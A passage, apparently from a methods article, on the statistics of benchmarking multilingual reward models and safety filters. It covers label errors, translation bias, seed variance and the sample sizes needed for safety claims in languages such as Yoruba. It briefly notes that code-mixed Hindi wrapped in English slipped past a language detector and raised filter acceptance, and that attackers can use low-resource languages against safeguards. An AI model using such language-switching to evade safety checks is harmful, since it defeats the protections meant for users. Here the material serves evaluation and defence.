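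The averages for the 3B models also combine gains in some categories with losses in others. In Chinese, the English-trained Llama model is 26.7 points better on reasoning and 14.0 points worse on chat. With 358 chat pairs and ψ = 0.30, the chat deficit is about five standard errors. The 7B model is also better on reasoning in Chinese, by 11.7 points, and worse on chat, by 12.9. Leaving out reasoning, which consists of maths and code, reduces the average lead of the 3B models from 4.0 points to 1.5 and turns both Chinese leads into deficits. The average is therefore a poor guide for developers of Chinese chatbots.

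The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that English preference data are good enough for a reward model built on a multilingual language model. *CroCo* relies on this claim when it uses an English-trained reward model to rank answers in seven languages. The 7B results of Hong and colleagues are consistent with the claim but do not rule out a moderate loss. In Spanish, at ψ = 0.20, the 95% interval for the English-trained model runs from 2.7 points worse to 0.9 points better.

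Hong and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, so their results can be compared with M-RewardBench. On M-RewardBench, GPT-4o scores 81.9% in Spanish and 79.8% in Chinese, a gap of 2.1 points. On the translations by Hong and colleagues, it scores 80.4% and 72.1%, a gap of 8.3 points. Sampling error in either gap is only about one point. The two tests use different translations and may also differ in section weights, prompts and the version of GPT-4o. Any of these differences could have moved the Chinese score by more than the 2.1-point gap on M-RewardBench.

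## Errors that more test items do not remove

A confidence interval on a benchmark score covers only the error from the choice of test items. Wrong labels, uneven translations and differences between training runs cause errors that stay the same size however many items the test has. On a large test, these errors can be statistically significant, and readers may mistake them for a property of the reward model.

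### Wrong labels

Suppose a share η of the pairs in a test have their "chosen" and "rejected" labels swapped at random. A reward model with true accuracy a then gets credit for its correct preferences on the properly labelled pairs and for its mistakes on the others:

measured accuracy = (1 − η)a + η(1 − a) = η + (1 − 2η)a

Gureja and colleagues had native speakers pick the better answer in a sample of M-RewardBench pairs and compared their choices with the benchmark's labels. Agreement was 80% to 87% at first and 94% to 98% after filtering and corrections. Every remaining disagreement counts as a label error in the table.

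| Language | Agreement | η | Score of a model with 85% true accuracy | Extra items needed to compare two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 98.0% | 2.0% | 83.6% | 9% |
| Indonesian | 95.3 | 4.7 | 81.7 | 22% |
| Hindi | 94.2 | 5.8 | 80.9 | 28% |

The model is equally accurate in all three languages but appears 2.7 points worse in Hindi than in Spanish. With 2,869 parallel pairs and ψ = 0.15, that false gap would be 3.7 standard errors. In the real M-RewardBench results, GPT-4 Turbo scores 1.5 points lower in Hindi than in Spanish, and GPT-4o scores 2.6 points lower. Label errors at these rates could explain both gaps, but not the 18.5-point gap of Tülu 2.5 13B RM.

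These error rates are uncertain. Gureja and colleagues do not state how many pairs the native speakers checked, and a separate check in their appendix used only 50. With 100 pairs per language, the difference in agreement between Hindi and Spanish would be 1.4 standard errors. Gureja and colleagues also attribute most of the disagreements to mistakes by the annotators, who preferred helpful but harmful answers on safety items, where the benchmark rewards refusal.

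Label errors also make it harder to compare two models in one language. A true difference δ shrinks to (1 − 2η)δ, while the discordance rate stays the same because it depends only on whether the models pick the same answer. The number of items needed therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)². In Hindi, detecting a 2-point difference at ψ = 0.15 would take about 3,800 items instead of 2,900. More items do solve this problem, since random label errors shrink the difference without reversing it.

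Errors in the English original carry over to every translation. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for likely label errors in several benchmarks, including the English RewardBench. After setting aside items on which all the language models agreed, they flagged 13% of RewardBench's chat items, 10% of chat-hard, 4% of safety and under 1% of reasoning. At those rates, about 3% of M-RewardBench's labels would be suspect in every language.

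Their method needs only a table of which models got which items right. It describes the probability that a model of ability θ agrees with an item's label as

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−s(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, s is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, c is the floor, and d is the ceiling that the strongest models approach. The method fits each item twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, stronger models agree with the label less often than weaker ones, which suggests that the label is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled, leaving aside items with no clear answer. GPT-5.4 made that judgement, so it is not fully independent of the strong models' opinions.

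The method works less well with fewer models. Its precision among the 100 most suspicious items fell from 98% with 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. It also assumes that stronger models are more often right, which may not hold in a language that all the models handle poorly. A Yoruba speaker should therefore check a flagged Yoruba item before anyone changes its label.

Other evidence suggests that RewardBench's labels are more accurate than this. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) had doctoral students in language processing re-annotate 50 of the items that its ten best models most often got wrong. Label errors should be unusually common among such items, yet the students' majority vote agreed with the benchmark 98% of the time. The two findings are hard to reconcile, although the models in the two studies may have failed on different items.

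Label errors can change the order of models if some models agree with the wrong labels more than others. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the label on 78% of flagged items, compared with 38% for its peers. If 5% of labels were wrong, that difference would give it a two-point advantage over them. The model may have seen the test items in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Either could also exaggerate the drop in its score from English to Hindi, if it repeats the wrong labels less often in Hindi. GPT-4 also helped set some chat-hard labels, which favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025).

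To measure η, two native speakers can label a random sample in each language without seeing the official labels, with a third settling disagreements. The corrected accuracy is then

a = (measured accuracy − η) / (1 − 2η)

With 500 relabelled pairs and a label error rate η near 6%, the 95% interval for η is about ±2 points. This adds about ±1.6 points of uncertainty to the corrected accuracy, roughly as much as the sampling error of the whole benchmark. The uncertainty from η can be reduced only by relabelling more pairs.

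People also differ on what counts as a label error. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of HH-RLHF, one of the preference sets that *Relic* translated. The audit flagged 450 of 8,552 test pairs. One arbitrator confirmed 191 errors, at least two of three confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38. A team should therefore publish its rule for calling a label wrong. If it drops a faulty pair, it should do so in every language to keep the items parallel.

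### Translation quality

Gureja and colleagues also translated their benchmark with NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model that is weaker than Google Translate. Scores were 1 to 3 points higher with Google Translate. This difference comes from the test text alone, and it is about as large as GPT-4 Turbo's average lead over GPT-4o. If Google Translate is better at Spanish than at Hindi, part of any gap in scores between the two languages may be due to translation quality.

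Users of a benchmark can easily lose track of how it was made. Zhou and colleagues describe M-RewardBench as "fully professionally human-translated", but its creators say they used machine translation followed by human checks and filtering. They also say they did not test whether human translations would change the scores or the ranking.

Machine translation may partly explain Zhou and colleagues' finding that reward models give higher scores to the same answers in lower-resource languages. English is the only one of their 23 languages with original text, and the trained reward models gave it the lowest average score.

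There is some evidence for such a reaction among prompted judges. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, tested whether judges prefer machine-translated text to human-written text:

1. They chose 30 languages, ten each with high, medium and low resources, and took 200 human-written passages in each.
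2. They made a second version of each passage by translating it into another language and back by machine.
3. They asked a judge to compare the two versions, in both orders.
4. Among the cases where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, they counted how often it chose the machine version.

GPT-4o showed little preference for machine translation in high-resource languages but a much stronger one in low-resource languages. Such a bias could produce part of the pattern that Zhou and colleagues found. Scoring human translations of the same answers in a few languages would show how much of the pattern comes from this bias.

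Pairwise accuracy is more likely to mislead when the two answers in a pair come from different sources. In MM-Eval's safety section, Son and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the safe answers directly in each language, but translated the harmful ones with Google Translate. They acknowledge that the safe answers are more fluent. A reward model can therefore get a pair right by favouring the more fluent answer, without detecting that the other is harmful.

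A preference for fluent text could explain why Tülu 2.5 13B RM prefers the safe answer much more often in Thai than in English, where the harmful answers needed no translation and fluency is less of a clue. It cannot explain why Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scores lower in Swahili than in English, because such a preference would have raised the Swahili score. Either that model is really worse at safety in Swahili or it favours machine-translated text, as GPT-4o does.

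A team can separate these explanations by writing the safe answers in English and translating both answers with the same system. If accuracy changes a lot, the difference in fluency was affecting the result. If a benchmark is already fully translated, a cheap check is to translate it again with a second system of similar quality and score every model on both versions. Any gap between languages that changes substantially with the translator is too uncertain to attribute to the reward model. This check misses faults that both systems share, so a sample of professional translations is still useful.

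### Items that change between languages

Even a perfect translation can change what an item tests. One Indonesian item asks about the effects of deliberately taking many sleeping pills. One answer is a refusal, and the other is a warning about serious complications and death. Gureja and colleagues list this item among those where a native speaker's preference differed from the English label. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the warning is safer than the refusal. A model may score low on such items only because its choices match those of the language's speakers.

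Items can also become easier in low-resource languages. In MM-Eval's reasoning section, reward models scored higher in these languages than in high-resource ones, probably because the wrong solutions were easier to spot. A reward model's score could therefore improve even as it becomes worse at judging Swahili maths.

Zhou and colleagues subtracted a constant for each language to make scores comparable, which reduced the gaps in acceptance rates by 61% on average. Part of the remainder came from individual items, as 18.8% of the variation in the adjusted scores was specific to particular combinations of item and language. Subtracting a constant for each language cannot remove this variation, which can change pairwise accuracy if it affects the chosen and rejected answers differently.

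Designers of school tests look for such items with an analysis of differential item functioning, which compares groups of test-takers on each item after allowing for their overall ability. For reward models, it works roughly as follows:

1. For each item, count how many models get it right in English and how many in Hindi.
2. Subtract the average difference between the two languages, so that a general weakness in Hindi does not count against any one item.
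3. List the items with the largest remaining differences, such as one that 21 of 23 models get right in English and only four in Hindi.
4. Have a Hindi speaker who also reads English compare the two versions.

If a few faulty items account for most of the gap, correcting them or dropping them in both languages will largely remove it. If the gap is spread over hundreds of items, the more likely cause is a general weakness in the models or the translation. The reviewers should also check some items that show no unusual difference between the languages. Otherwise the team will remove only faults that make Hindi look harder and miss those that make it look easier.

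### Variation between training runs

A ranking of training methods, unlike a ranking of finished models, also depends on chance differences between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* trained a Greek reasoning model three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training data and some starting values. On the same 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

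The number of runs needed per method follows a formula like the one for test items. If σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference to detect,

runs per method = 2 × ((z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) × σ / Δ)²

For 90% power, the study needed about 11 runs per method to confirm its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to confirm an effect of 3.2 points. It lacked the resources for either. Three runs are also too few to estimate σ precisely. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the 95% confidence interval for σ is 2.3 to 28 points.

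These were language models that wrote out answers, and part of the drop in the weak run came from answers in the wrong format. A trained scoring model cannot fail that way, so its accuracy may vary less. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for models trained with five seeds each on English language-understanding tasks. On the three most variable tasks, the standard deviation was 3.5 to 4.3 points.

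Reward models vary between training runs, even under very similar conditions. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data and the same frozen language model, so only the final scoring part could differ. The gap in reward between the accepted and rejected answers still varied substantially across the ten models. This does not show how much accuracy varied, because the gap can change size without changing sign.

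Hong and colleagues' comparison of English and target-language training data shows why σ matters. The 4.3-point lead of their English-trained Llama 3.2 3B reward model in Spanish rests on one published model per method. If σ were 1 point, the lead would be three standard errors from training variation alone. If σ were 2 points, it would be only 1.5. With K runs of each method and n test pairs, the standard error of the difference is roughly

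√(2σ²/K + ψ/n)

With σ = 1, K = 1, ψ = 0.15 and 2,869 pairs, the standard error of the difference between two methods is 1.6 points. An unlimited number of pairs would reduce it only to 1.4, while four runs of each method would reduce it to about 1.0. Four runs also give about 80% power to detect a 2-point difference between methods if sampling error is negligible. A team that can train each method only once should limit its claim to the two models it trained.

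### Whether a higher rank means a more useful model

A correct ranking can still be a poor guide to which reward model works best in use. The most direct multilingual evidence is Son and colleagues' best-of-32 test on maths problems, in which MM-Eval scores explained 85% of the variation in the results (R² = 0.848, p = 0.027). But the test included only five reward models, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. Son and colleagues also tested RewardBench and M-RewardBench, and the MM-Eval result misses the threshold of p < 0.017 that a Bonferroni correction for three benchmarks would require. The result is encouraging but does not establish that MM-Eval predicts which reward models work best in use.

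The largest experiment on training outcomes measured its results mainly in English. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used nine reward models to train nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the versions' answers. Four of the nine versions scored slightly below the untrained original, including the one trained with the largest reward model, Nemotron-4-340B. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse outcomes.

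Accuracy on a large set of real human preferences was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77, but the 95% interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.95. A reward model's score in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that the language model exploits any weak area of the reward model during training. If that also holds for languages, a developer training a multilingual chatbot should look at a reward model's worst languages as well as its average. This remains untested, because Frick and colleagues compared types of prompt, not languages.

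Even a large difference in benchmark scores may have little effect on training. Malik and colleagues list six reward models built from the same family of language models, with RewardBench 2 scores from 59.9% to 68.7%. After reinforcement learning with these reward models, the language models' average results ranged only from 59.5 to 60.4. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, compares three benchmarks with best-of-N and training results. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with training results. The published values suggest that the comparison included only six reward models, in which case a correlation would have to reach 0.89 to be significant.

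In all these studies the reward model is the unit of observation, so adding test pairs does little to narrow the intervals. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes about 29 reward models. Few teams can run 29 rounds of reinforcement learning, but best-of-N sampling needs no training and takes much less compute to test.

A developer choosing a reward model for Vietnamese can test the candidates directly instead of relying on the correlation. The developer collects a few hundred Vietnamese prompts typical of the intended use, has the language model write 16 answers to each, and has every candidate pick one. Native speakers then compare the picks without knowing which reward model made them. No comparison is needed when two candidates pick the same answer. The benchmark is still useful for deciding which three or four candidates to include.

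## Choosing benchmark sizes for safety claims in low-resource languages

A developer who finds no significant difference between a reward model's English and Tagalog scores on a small test cannot conclude that the model is equally safe in both languages. To support a safety claim, the developer has to assume that the model is unsafe in Tagalog until the data rule this out.

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put the same 75 harmful requests to a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in English and five other languages. An automatic classifier labelled none of the English replies unsafe, but 5 to 8 of the replies in each other language, including 5 in Tagalog. An exact McNemar test comparing Tagalog with English gives p = 0.06, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. Yet the 95% interval for the unsafe rate in Tagalog is 2.9% to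 14.7%.

Pooling the five languages gives p = 0.0013, assuming that translations of the same request are independent. Even if the same eight requests caused all 35 unsafe replies, p would be 0.008. The labels are a larger source of doubt, because no one who speaks the languages checked them.

Government AI safety institutes from several countries tested two language models in ten languages in the *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026). In the Cantonese chapter, they report "no significant disparity" with English in how often the models gave unacceptable replies, based on 148 prompts. At a discordance rate (ψ) of 0.15, a test of that size has 80% power to detect only gaps of at least 8.9 percentage points.

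### A ceiling on errors

The simplest safety claim puts a ceiling on the error rate, such as "the filter passes fewer than 1% of harmful answers in Yoruba". If the true rate were exactly p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent items would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The claim has 95% confidence when that chance is at most 5%, which requires

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a ceiling of 1%, this gives 299 items without an error, and for 5% it gives 59. A useful approximation is that zero errors in n items support a ceiling of 3/n. (Gaikwad's table shows an upper limit of 7.1% for zero unsafe replies out of 50, instead of about 6%, because it uses two-sided Wilson intervals.)

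A plan that allows no errors is hard to pass, even for a good filter. A filter with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the ceiling, would get through 299 items without an error only 22% of the time. Allowing one or two errors takes more items but gives a good filter a better chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Items for "below 5%" | Items for "below 1%" | Items for "below 1%", 23 languages jointly | Chance of passing the single-language 1% test if the true rate is 0.1% |
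|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 611 per language | 74% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 834 | 92% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 1,026 | 97% |

The joint column applies a Bonferroni correction. It suits a developer who will publish a list of whichever languages pass and wants 95% confidence that every language on the list belongs there. A developer who will make the claim only if all 23 languages pass needs only 299 items per language. If any language has a true error rate above 1%, it has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the developer has at most a 5% chance of making a false claim. However, with a test of this size that allows no errors, 23 languages that each have a true error rate of 0.1% would all pass only about once in a thousand attempts.

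Pairwise accuracy is usually too low to support a claim that the error rate is below 1%. In the safety results of Zhou and colleagues, the trained reward models ranked between 75% and 93% of pairs correctly, depending on the model and language. An error rate that low is realistic only for a narrower task, such as blocking clearly dangerous instructions with a strict cut-off.

The harmful answers in the test also have to be fluent. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in ten African languages and found that many failed to help with unsafe requests only because they could not write the language well enough. Gaikwad dropped the requests for song lyrics because the model could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Rejecting 299 garbled answers is little evidence that a reward model would reject the well-written harmful answers that a better language model would produce.

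### No worse than English

A developer who already accepts a reward model's performance in English may only need to show that another language is not much worse. This is a non-inferiority test. The developer fixes a margin m in advance, measures the accuracy gap on parallel items, and makes the claim if

gap + 1.645 × standard error < m

The left side is the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval. If the true gap is zero, 80% power requires about

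n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × ψ / m² = 6.18 × ψ / m²

The last column of the table is for an equivalence claim, meaning that the accuracies differ by less than the margin in either direction. This claim requires more items because both ends of the interval must stay inside the margin.

| Margin | ψ = 0.10 | ψ = 0.15 | ψ = 0.25 | Equivalence, ψ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 370 | 620 | 510 |
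| 3 points | 690 | 1,030 | 1,720 | 1,430 |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 2,320 | 3,860 | 3,210 |

These figures are optimistic for a low-resource language, where the true gap is probably above zero. If the model is 1 point worse, only 2 points of a 3-point margin are left, and at ψ = 0.15 the test needs 2,320 items instead of 1,030. If the items are not parallel, a 5-point margin requires about 790 items in each language at 80% accuracy. A claim about the order of several reward models requires the rank intervals and sample sizes described earlier for rankings.

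Matching English can also be a low standard. In the joint exercise, the models' replies to privacy prompts were acceptable 8 to 14 percentage points less often in English than in the best other language. Vij and colleagues report that all languages stay within about 10–15% of English, but if 90% of English replies were acceptable, a language 10 points lower would have twice as many unacceptable ones.

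### Claims about a cut-off

Accuracy on pairs can be the wrong measure for a reward model used as a filter. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, for instance, ranked pairs about equally well in English and Ukrainian but let far more Ukrainian answers through.

Zhou and colleagues tested four trained reward models and four prompted judges that rate single answers from 1 to 5. They took the rejected answer from 100 pairs in each of the four RewardBench sections, in 23 languages including English, so each model scored 9,200 answers. For each model and section, they set one cut-off at the median score and counted how many answers in each language passed.

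The trained models gave higher scores to languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81 between the amount of text and the average score). The prompted judges' average ratings ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. Two judges added later, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with acceptance gaps of 20 and 33 points between languages on safety.

The study's headline gap between languages, up to 43 points, appears to be the average of the four trained models on chat-hard, since English and Ukrainian already differ by 44 points on safety. With 100 answers per language, that 44-point gap is at least 5.2 standard errors, whatever the discordance rate, and would remain significant after correcting for all 253 pairs of languages in all 16 combinations of model and section. The six-point difference in pairwise accuracy between the same two languages, 93% against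 87%, is barely distinguishable from chance with so few pairs per language.

Some details of the study limit what it shows about harmful content. In about a third of RewardBench's safety pairs, the prompt is harmless but sounds dangerous, and the rejected answer is a needless refusal, so the acceptance rates mix harmful answers with overcautious ones. The example about free speech and hate speech is also hard to reconcile with a median cut-off. Elsewhere in the study, the same model's median safety score is −22.06 in English and −13.45 in Hindi, so a median cut-off would probably have passed the English answer, which scored −4.51. Finally, all 23 languages have medium or high resources, so it is unknown whether the scores rise further in a low-resource language like Yoruba.

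After the constant correction for each language, the average acceptance gap was still 12 points, but most of that may be sampling noise. If scores are roughly normally distributed, then with 100 answers per language, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages.

The sample for a claim about a cut-off consists of harmful answers, and its size depends on the claim:

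- Estimating the share of harmful answers that pass to within 5 points takes up to 385 answers.
- Showing that this share is at most 5 points higher than in English takes about 500 parallel answers if the true shares are equal, and a 3-point margin takes about 1,370. These figures assume ψ = 0.20, because the scores of Zhou and colleagues imply that two languages would disagree on about a fifth of answers at a median cut-off even without a shift between them.
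- Showing that fewer than 1% pass takes 299 answers, none of which pass.

A developer can also use the last calculation to choose a cut-off, by scoring 299 independent harmful answers in Yoruba and setting the cut-off at the highest score. With 95% confidence, fewer than 1% of similar answers will score above it. The developer then has to check how many good answers the filter still lets through.

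Separate cut-offs only work if the system correctly identifies the language. Zhou and colleagues wrapped Hindi content in English text, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of these mixed prompts as English. When they applied the English cut-off to the mixed prompts, acceptance rose from 50% to 75%. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and noted that mixing languages is normal in many African settings. A filter for such a setting needs a separate sample of mixed-language answers.

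### What current safety sets can support

Most multilingual safety datasets contain prompts but no answer pairs. They test whether a language model replies safely or a classifier recognises danger, so a developer has to add answer pairs before using them to test a reward model. Their sizes still show how much data is available in each language.

Azime and colleagues provide about 1,000 test prompts per language, half of them unsafe, and say that earlier African sets typically have a few hundred. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) has 500 prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages, and 330 of the 500 fall into harm categories. *BabelSafe* (2026) lists the sizes of three older sets, XSafety, PolyGuardPrompts and MultiJail. XThreatBench comes from *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026).

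The last two columns show the lowest ceiling on the error rate that each set could support, with 95% confidence, if a reward model made no errors. Where a source gives only totals, the figures are based on an assumed even split across languages and categories.

| Test set | Languages | Items per language | Items per harm category | Ceiling per language | Ceiling per category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
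| XSafety | 10 | 2,800 | 200 | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | about 1,700 | about 120 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| Joint testing exercise | 10 | up to 699 | 100 to 251 | 0.4% | 3.0% to 1.2% |
| AfriGuard, unsafe prompts | 10 | about 500 | about 50 | 0.6% | 5.8% |
| IndicSafe, harm categories | 12 | 330 | 45 to 51 | 0.9% | 6.4% to 5.7% |
| MultiJail | 10 | 315 | – | 0.9% | – |
| XThreatBench | 12 | 250 | 25 | 1.2% | 11% |

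Most of these sets are large enough to support a 1% ceiling for a language as a whole, but none is large enough for a single harm category. AfriGuard has 50 unsafe prompts per category, which is too few even for a claim of "below 5%", since that needs 59. A reward model could therefore pass an overall test in Hausa while failing on one type of harm. To publish a list of which of ten categories are below 1%, a developer would need 528 items in each, or 5,280 in total.

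The real ceilings may be higher. The joint exercise includes some harmless prompts, and the totals for other sets may include them too. AfriGuard has about 250 scenarios per language, each with two unsafe prompts. If both prompts in a scenario always gave the same result, the lowest ceiling the set could support would be 1.2%.

Many languages have no safety benchmark. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, notes that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Lemofouet and colleagues found that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions.

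For the smallest languages, producing even a few hundred items is a large project. Küpers (2026), in *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark*, plans 600 translation items for Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two written varieties of a Namibian language that the main commercial translation services do not cover. Two translators will do the work, and both will translate the same 30 items to check their agreement. The subset reserved for headline scores has about nine items for each linguistic feature, such as negation. That may be enough to notice a pattern in translations, but in a safety test, nine items without an error would support only the claim that the error rate is below 28%.

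### More languages or more items

Suppose a developer can pay native speakers to write or check 6,000 items. The best way to divide them depends on the claim.

| Plan | Items per language | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| 11 languages | 537 | a list of languages with error rates below 1%, with 95% confidence in the whole list |
| 20 languages | 299 | "below 1%" for each language taken separately |
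| 200 languages | 30 | finding languages with very high error rates |

With 30 items, a test has a 96% chance of showing at least one error in a language where the reward model fails on 10% of items. If the model fails on 1%, the chance is only 26%. A 30-item test is therefore useful for finding the worst languages but not for declaring any language safe. A developer can screen many languages with 30 items each and then test the important or suspicious ones with more. The second test needs new items, because the developer used results from the old ones to choose those languages.

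For a claim about the average gap between English and other languages, the best number of items per language balances two kinds of variation. Let σ be the standard deviation of the result from item to item and τ the standard deviation of the true gap from language to language. If adding a language costs as much as C extra items, the most efficient number is

items per language = √C × σ / τ

With ψ = 0.15, σ is about 39 points. If τ is 2 points and finding and training annotators for a language costs as much as 100 items, the answer is about 190 items. This assumes the developer samples the languages from the group the claim is about.

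The Frontier Model Forum suggests tiers: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others, and a minimum level of safety for low-resource languages. It recommends covering more languages when testing attempts to get around safeguards, because attackers can use any language, including one with few ordinary users. A developer who follows this advice should publish the ceiling each tier supports, so that nobody mistakes a 30-item check for a full test.

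### Stopping early

Items in low-resource languages often arrive in batches, and checking the results after each one makes false findings more likely. Testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches gives an overall false positive rate of about 14%.

The same problem affects ceilings. Suppose a developer plans to pass a model if it makes no errors on 299 items, sees one error, and extends the test to 473 items, where one error is allowed. If the true error rate is 1%, the chance of passing is 7.6% instead of 5%. A valid two-step plan, fixed in advance, would pass the model if it made no errors on the first 368 items or one error on 555 items in total. Stopping as soon as the model has failed is always safe, because it cannot create a false claim of safety.

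Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows a check after every item. To test the claim "below 1%" for a filter that the developer hopes has an error rate of 0.1%:

1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After each correct result, multiply the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009.
3. After each error, multiply it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
4. Make the claim when the score reaches 20.

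If the true error rate is 1% or more, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Without errors, it reaches 20 after 332 items, and each error adds about 255 items. To be able to check the results at any time, the developer needs 33 extra items in the best case.

A similar rule works for comparing two reward models. For each pair on which they disagree, the developer multiplies the score by 1.2 if the new model is right and by 0.8 if the old one is, and stops when the score reaches 20. After 60 disagreements, reaching 20 requires a split of at least 41 to 19 in the new model's favor. A one-sided test planned for exactly 60 disagreements would require only 37 to 23.

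Both rules require independent items in random order. If all the easy items come first, the score can reach 20 before the test gets to the hard ones. The developer also has to choose the multipliers before seeing any results.

### Combining human and automatic labels

Automatic judges can label thousands of items cheaply, but their reliability varies by language. Vij and colleagues found that a prompted judge disagreed with human annotators on 6.7% of replies in Korean, 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The judge's most common error, which more automatic labels would not correct, was to accept replies that began with a warning but then gave harmful information.

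Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the automatic labels. Suppose a judge labels N items, and people and the judge both label n others. Let f be the result according to the judge and Y the result according to people. Then

estimate = (average of f on the N items) + (average of Y − f on the n items)

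standard error = √( var(f)/N + var(Y − f)/n )

The second average estimates the judge's bias, so the result is correct on average even if the judge is poor. A poor judge just adds little information. Take 200 human labels, 2,000 automatic ones and a true rate of 80%:

| Judge disagrees with people on | Standard error | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| human labels only | 2.8 points | 200 |
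| 6.7% of items, as in Korean | 2.0 | 385 |
| 15.0%, as in Telugu | 2.9 | 193 |

The Korean-level judge nearly doubles the value of the human labels, while the Telugu-level judge makes the estimate slightly worse. A later version of the method gives poor automatic labels less weight, so they do not make the estimate worse in large samples.

*IndicSafe* has the right kind of data. GPT-4o labelled 60,000 replies, and bilingual annotators checked 3,000 of them, or about 250 per language. GPT-4o and the annotators agreed moderately (κ = 0.64). If they agreed about as well on whether a reply is safe or unsafe, even an unlimited number of automatic labels would make the 250 human labels only as informative as about 420. Each model has about 25 human labels per language, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the formula.

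The method works only if the human-labelled items are a random sample of the same kind of items the judge labels. If people check only the cases where the judge was unsure, the correction will be wrong. The human-labelled items also have to be in the language being evaluated, because a correction estimated in Korean does not apply to Telugu.

Automatic labels help least with claims about rare errors. If the judge finds no harmful answers among 2,000 that passed a filter, and people find none in a sample of 200 of them, the judge may still be missing harmful answers in up to 1.5% of cases. That limit depends on how many answers people check, so adding more automatic labels doesn't lower it.

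### A plan for Yoruba

Suppose a developer wants to use one reward model in Yoruba, both to choose between answers and to filter harmful ones. AfriGuard has 996 Yoruba test prompts from 249 scenarios, with English versions. Of these prompts, 498 are unsafe, and each unsafe prompt has a refusal but no harmful answer to compare it with.

1. **Fix the claims.** On safety pairs, accuracy in Yoruba is less than 5 points below English. The filter passes fewer than 1% of harmful answers. The developer will use the model only if it meets both requirements, so each test can use the full 5% error rate.

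2. **Complete the pairs.** The developer adds a harmful answer to each of the 498 unsafe prompts and translates both answers in the same way. Two Yoruba speakers check the text and pick the better answer without seeing the intended label, and a third settles disagreements.

3. **Check the size.** At ψ = 0.15, a 5-point margin takes about 370 independent pairs. Each scenario has two pairs, and if their results have a correlation of 0.28, the number rises to 475, so 498 are enough. The developer can count the total disagreements between the two languages without looking at which one did better. If ψ turns out to be 0.25, the test needs about 790 pairs, or the developer has to accept a margin of 6.3 points before seeing more.

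4. **Set the cut-off.** For independent items, the developer takes one harmful answer from each scenario. That gives 249, so 50 new scenarios are needed to reach 299. The cut-off is the highest of the 299 scores. The developer then measures how many good answers to AfriGuard's 498 safe prompts score above it. If the filter blocks most of them, this reward model is not usable as a Yoruba filter with a 1% ceiling.

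5. **Test mixed language.** Another 59 harmful answers that mix Yoruba and English, none of which pass, would support a ceiling of 5% for such text.

6. **Apply the rules.** Suppose the model is right only in English on 45 pairs and only in Yoruba on 33. The gap is 2.4 points, with a standard error of 2.0 after allowing for the shared scenarios. An ordinary test finds no significant difference (p = 0.23). But the upper limit is 5.7 points, above the margin, so the developer cannot make the claim. With a split of 41 to 37, the upper limit would be 4.1 points and the claim would hold.

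The plan takes about 600 checked items, roughly the size of Küpers' benchmark, and covers Yoruba as a whole. With about 50 unsafe prompts per harm category, the developer can look for categories with many errors but cannot certify any category.

### What to report

The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, harm category, method of attack and disagreement between raters, instead of a single overall score. For a reader to check a safety claim about a reward model, the report should also include:

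- the claim, its margin or ceiling, and the date when the developer fixed it
- the number of items per language and harm category, and how many separate prompts or scenarios they come from
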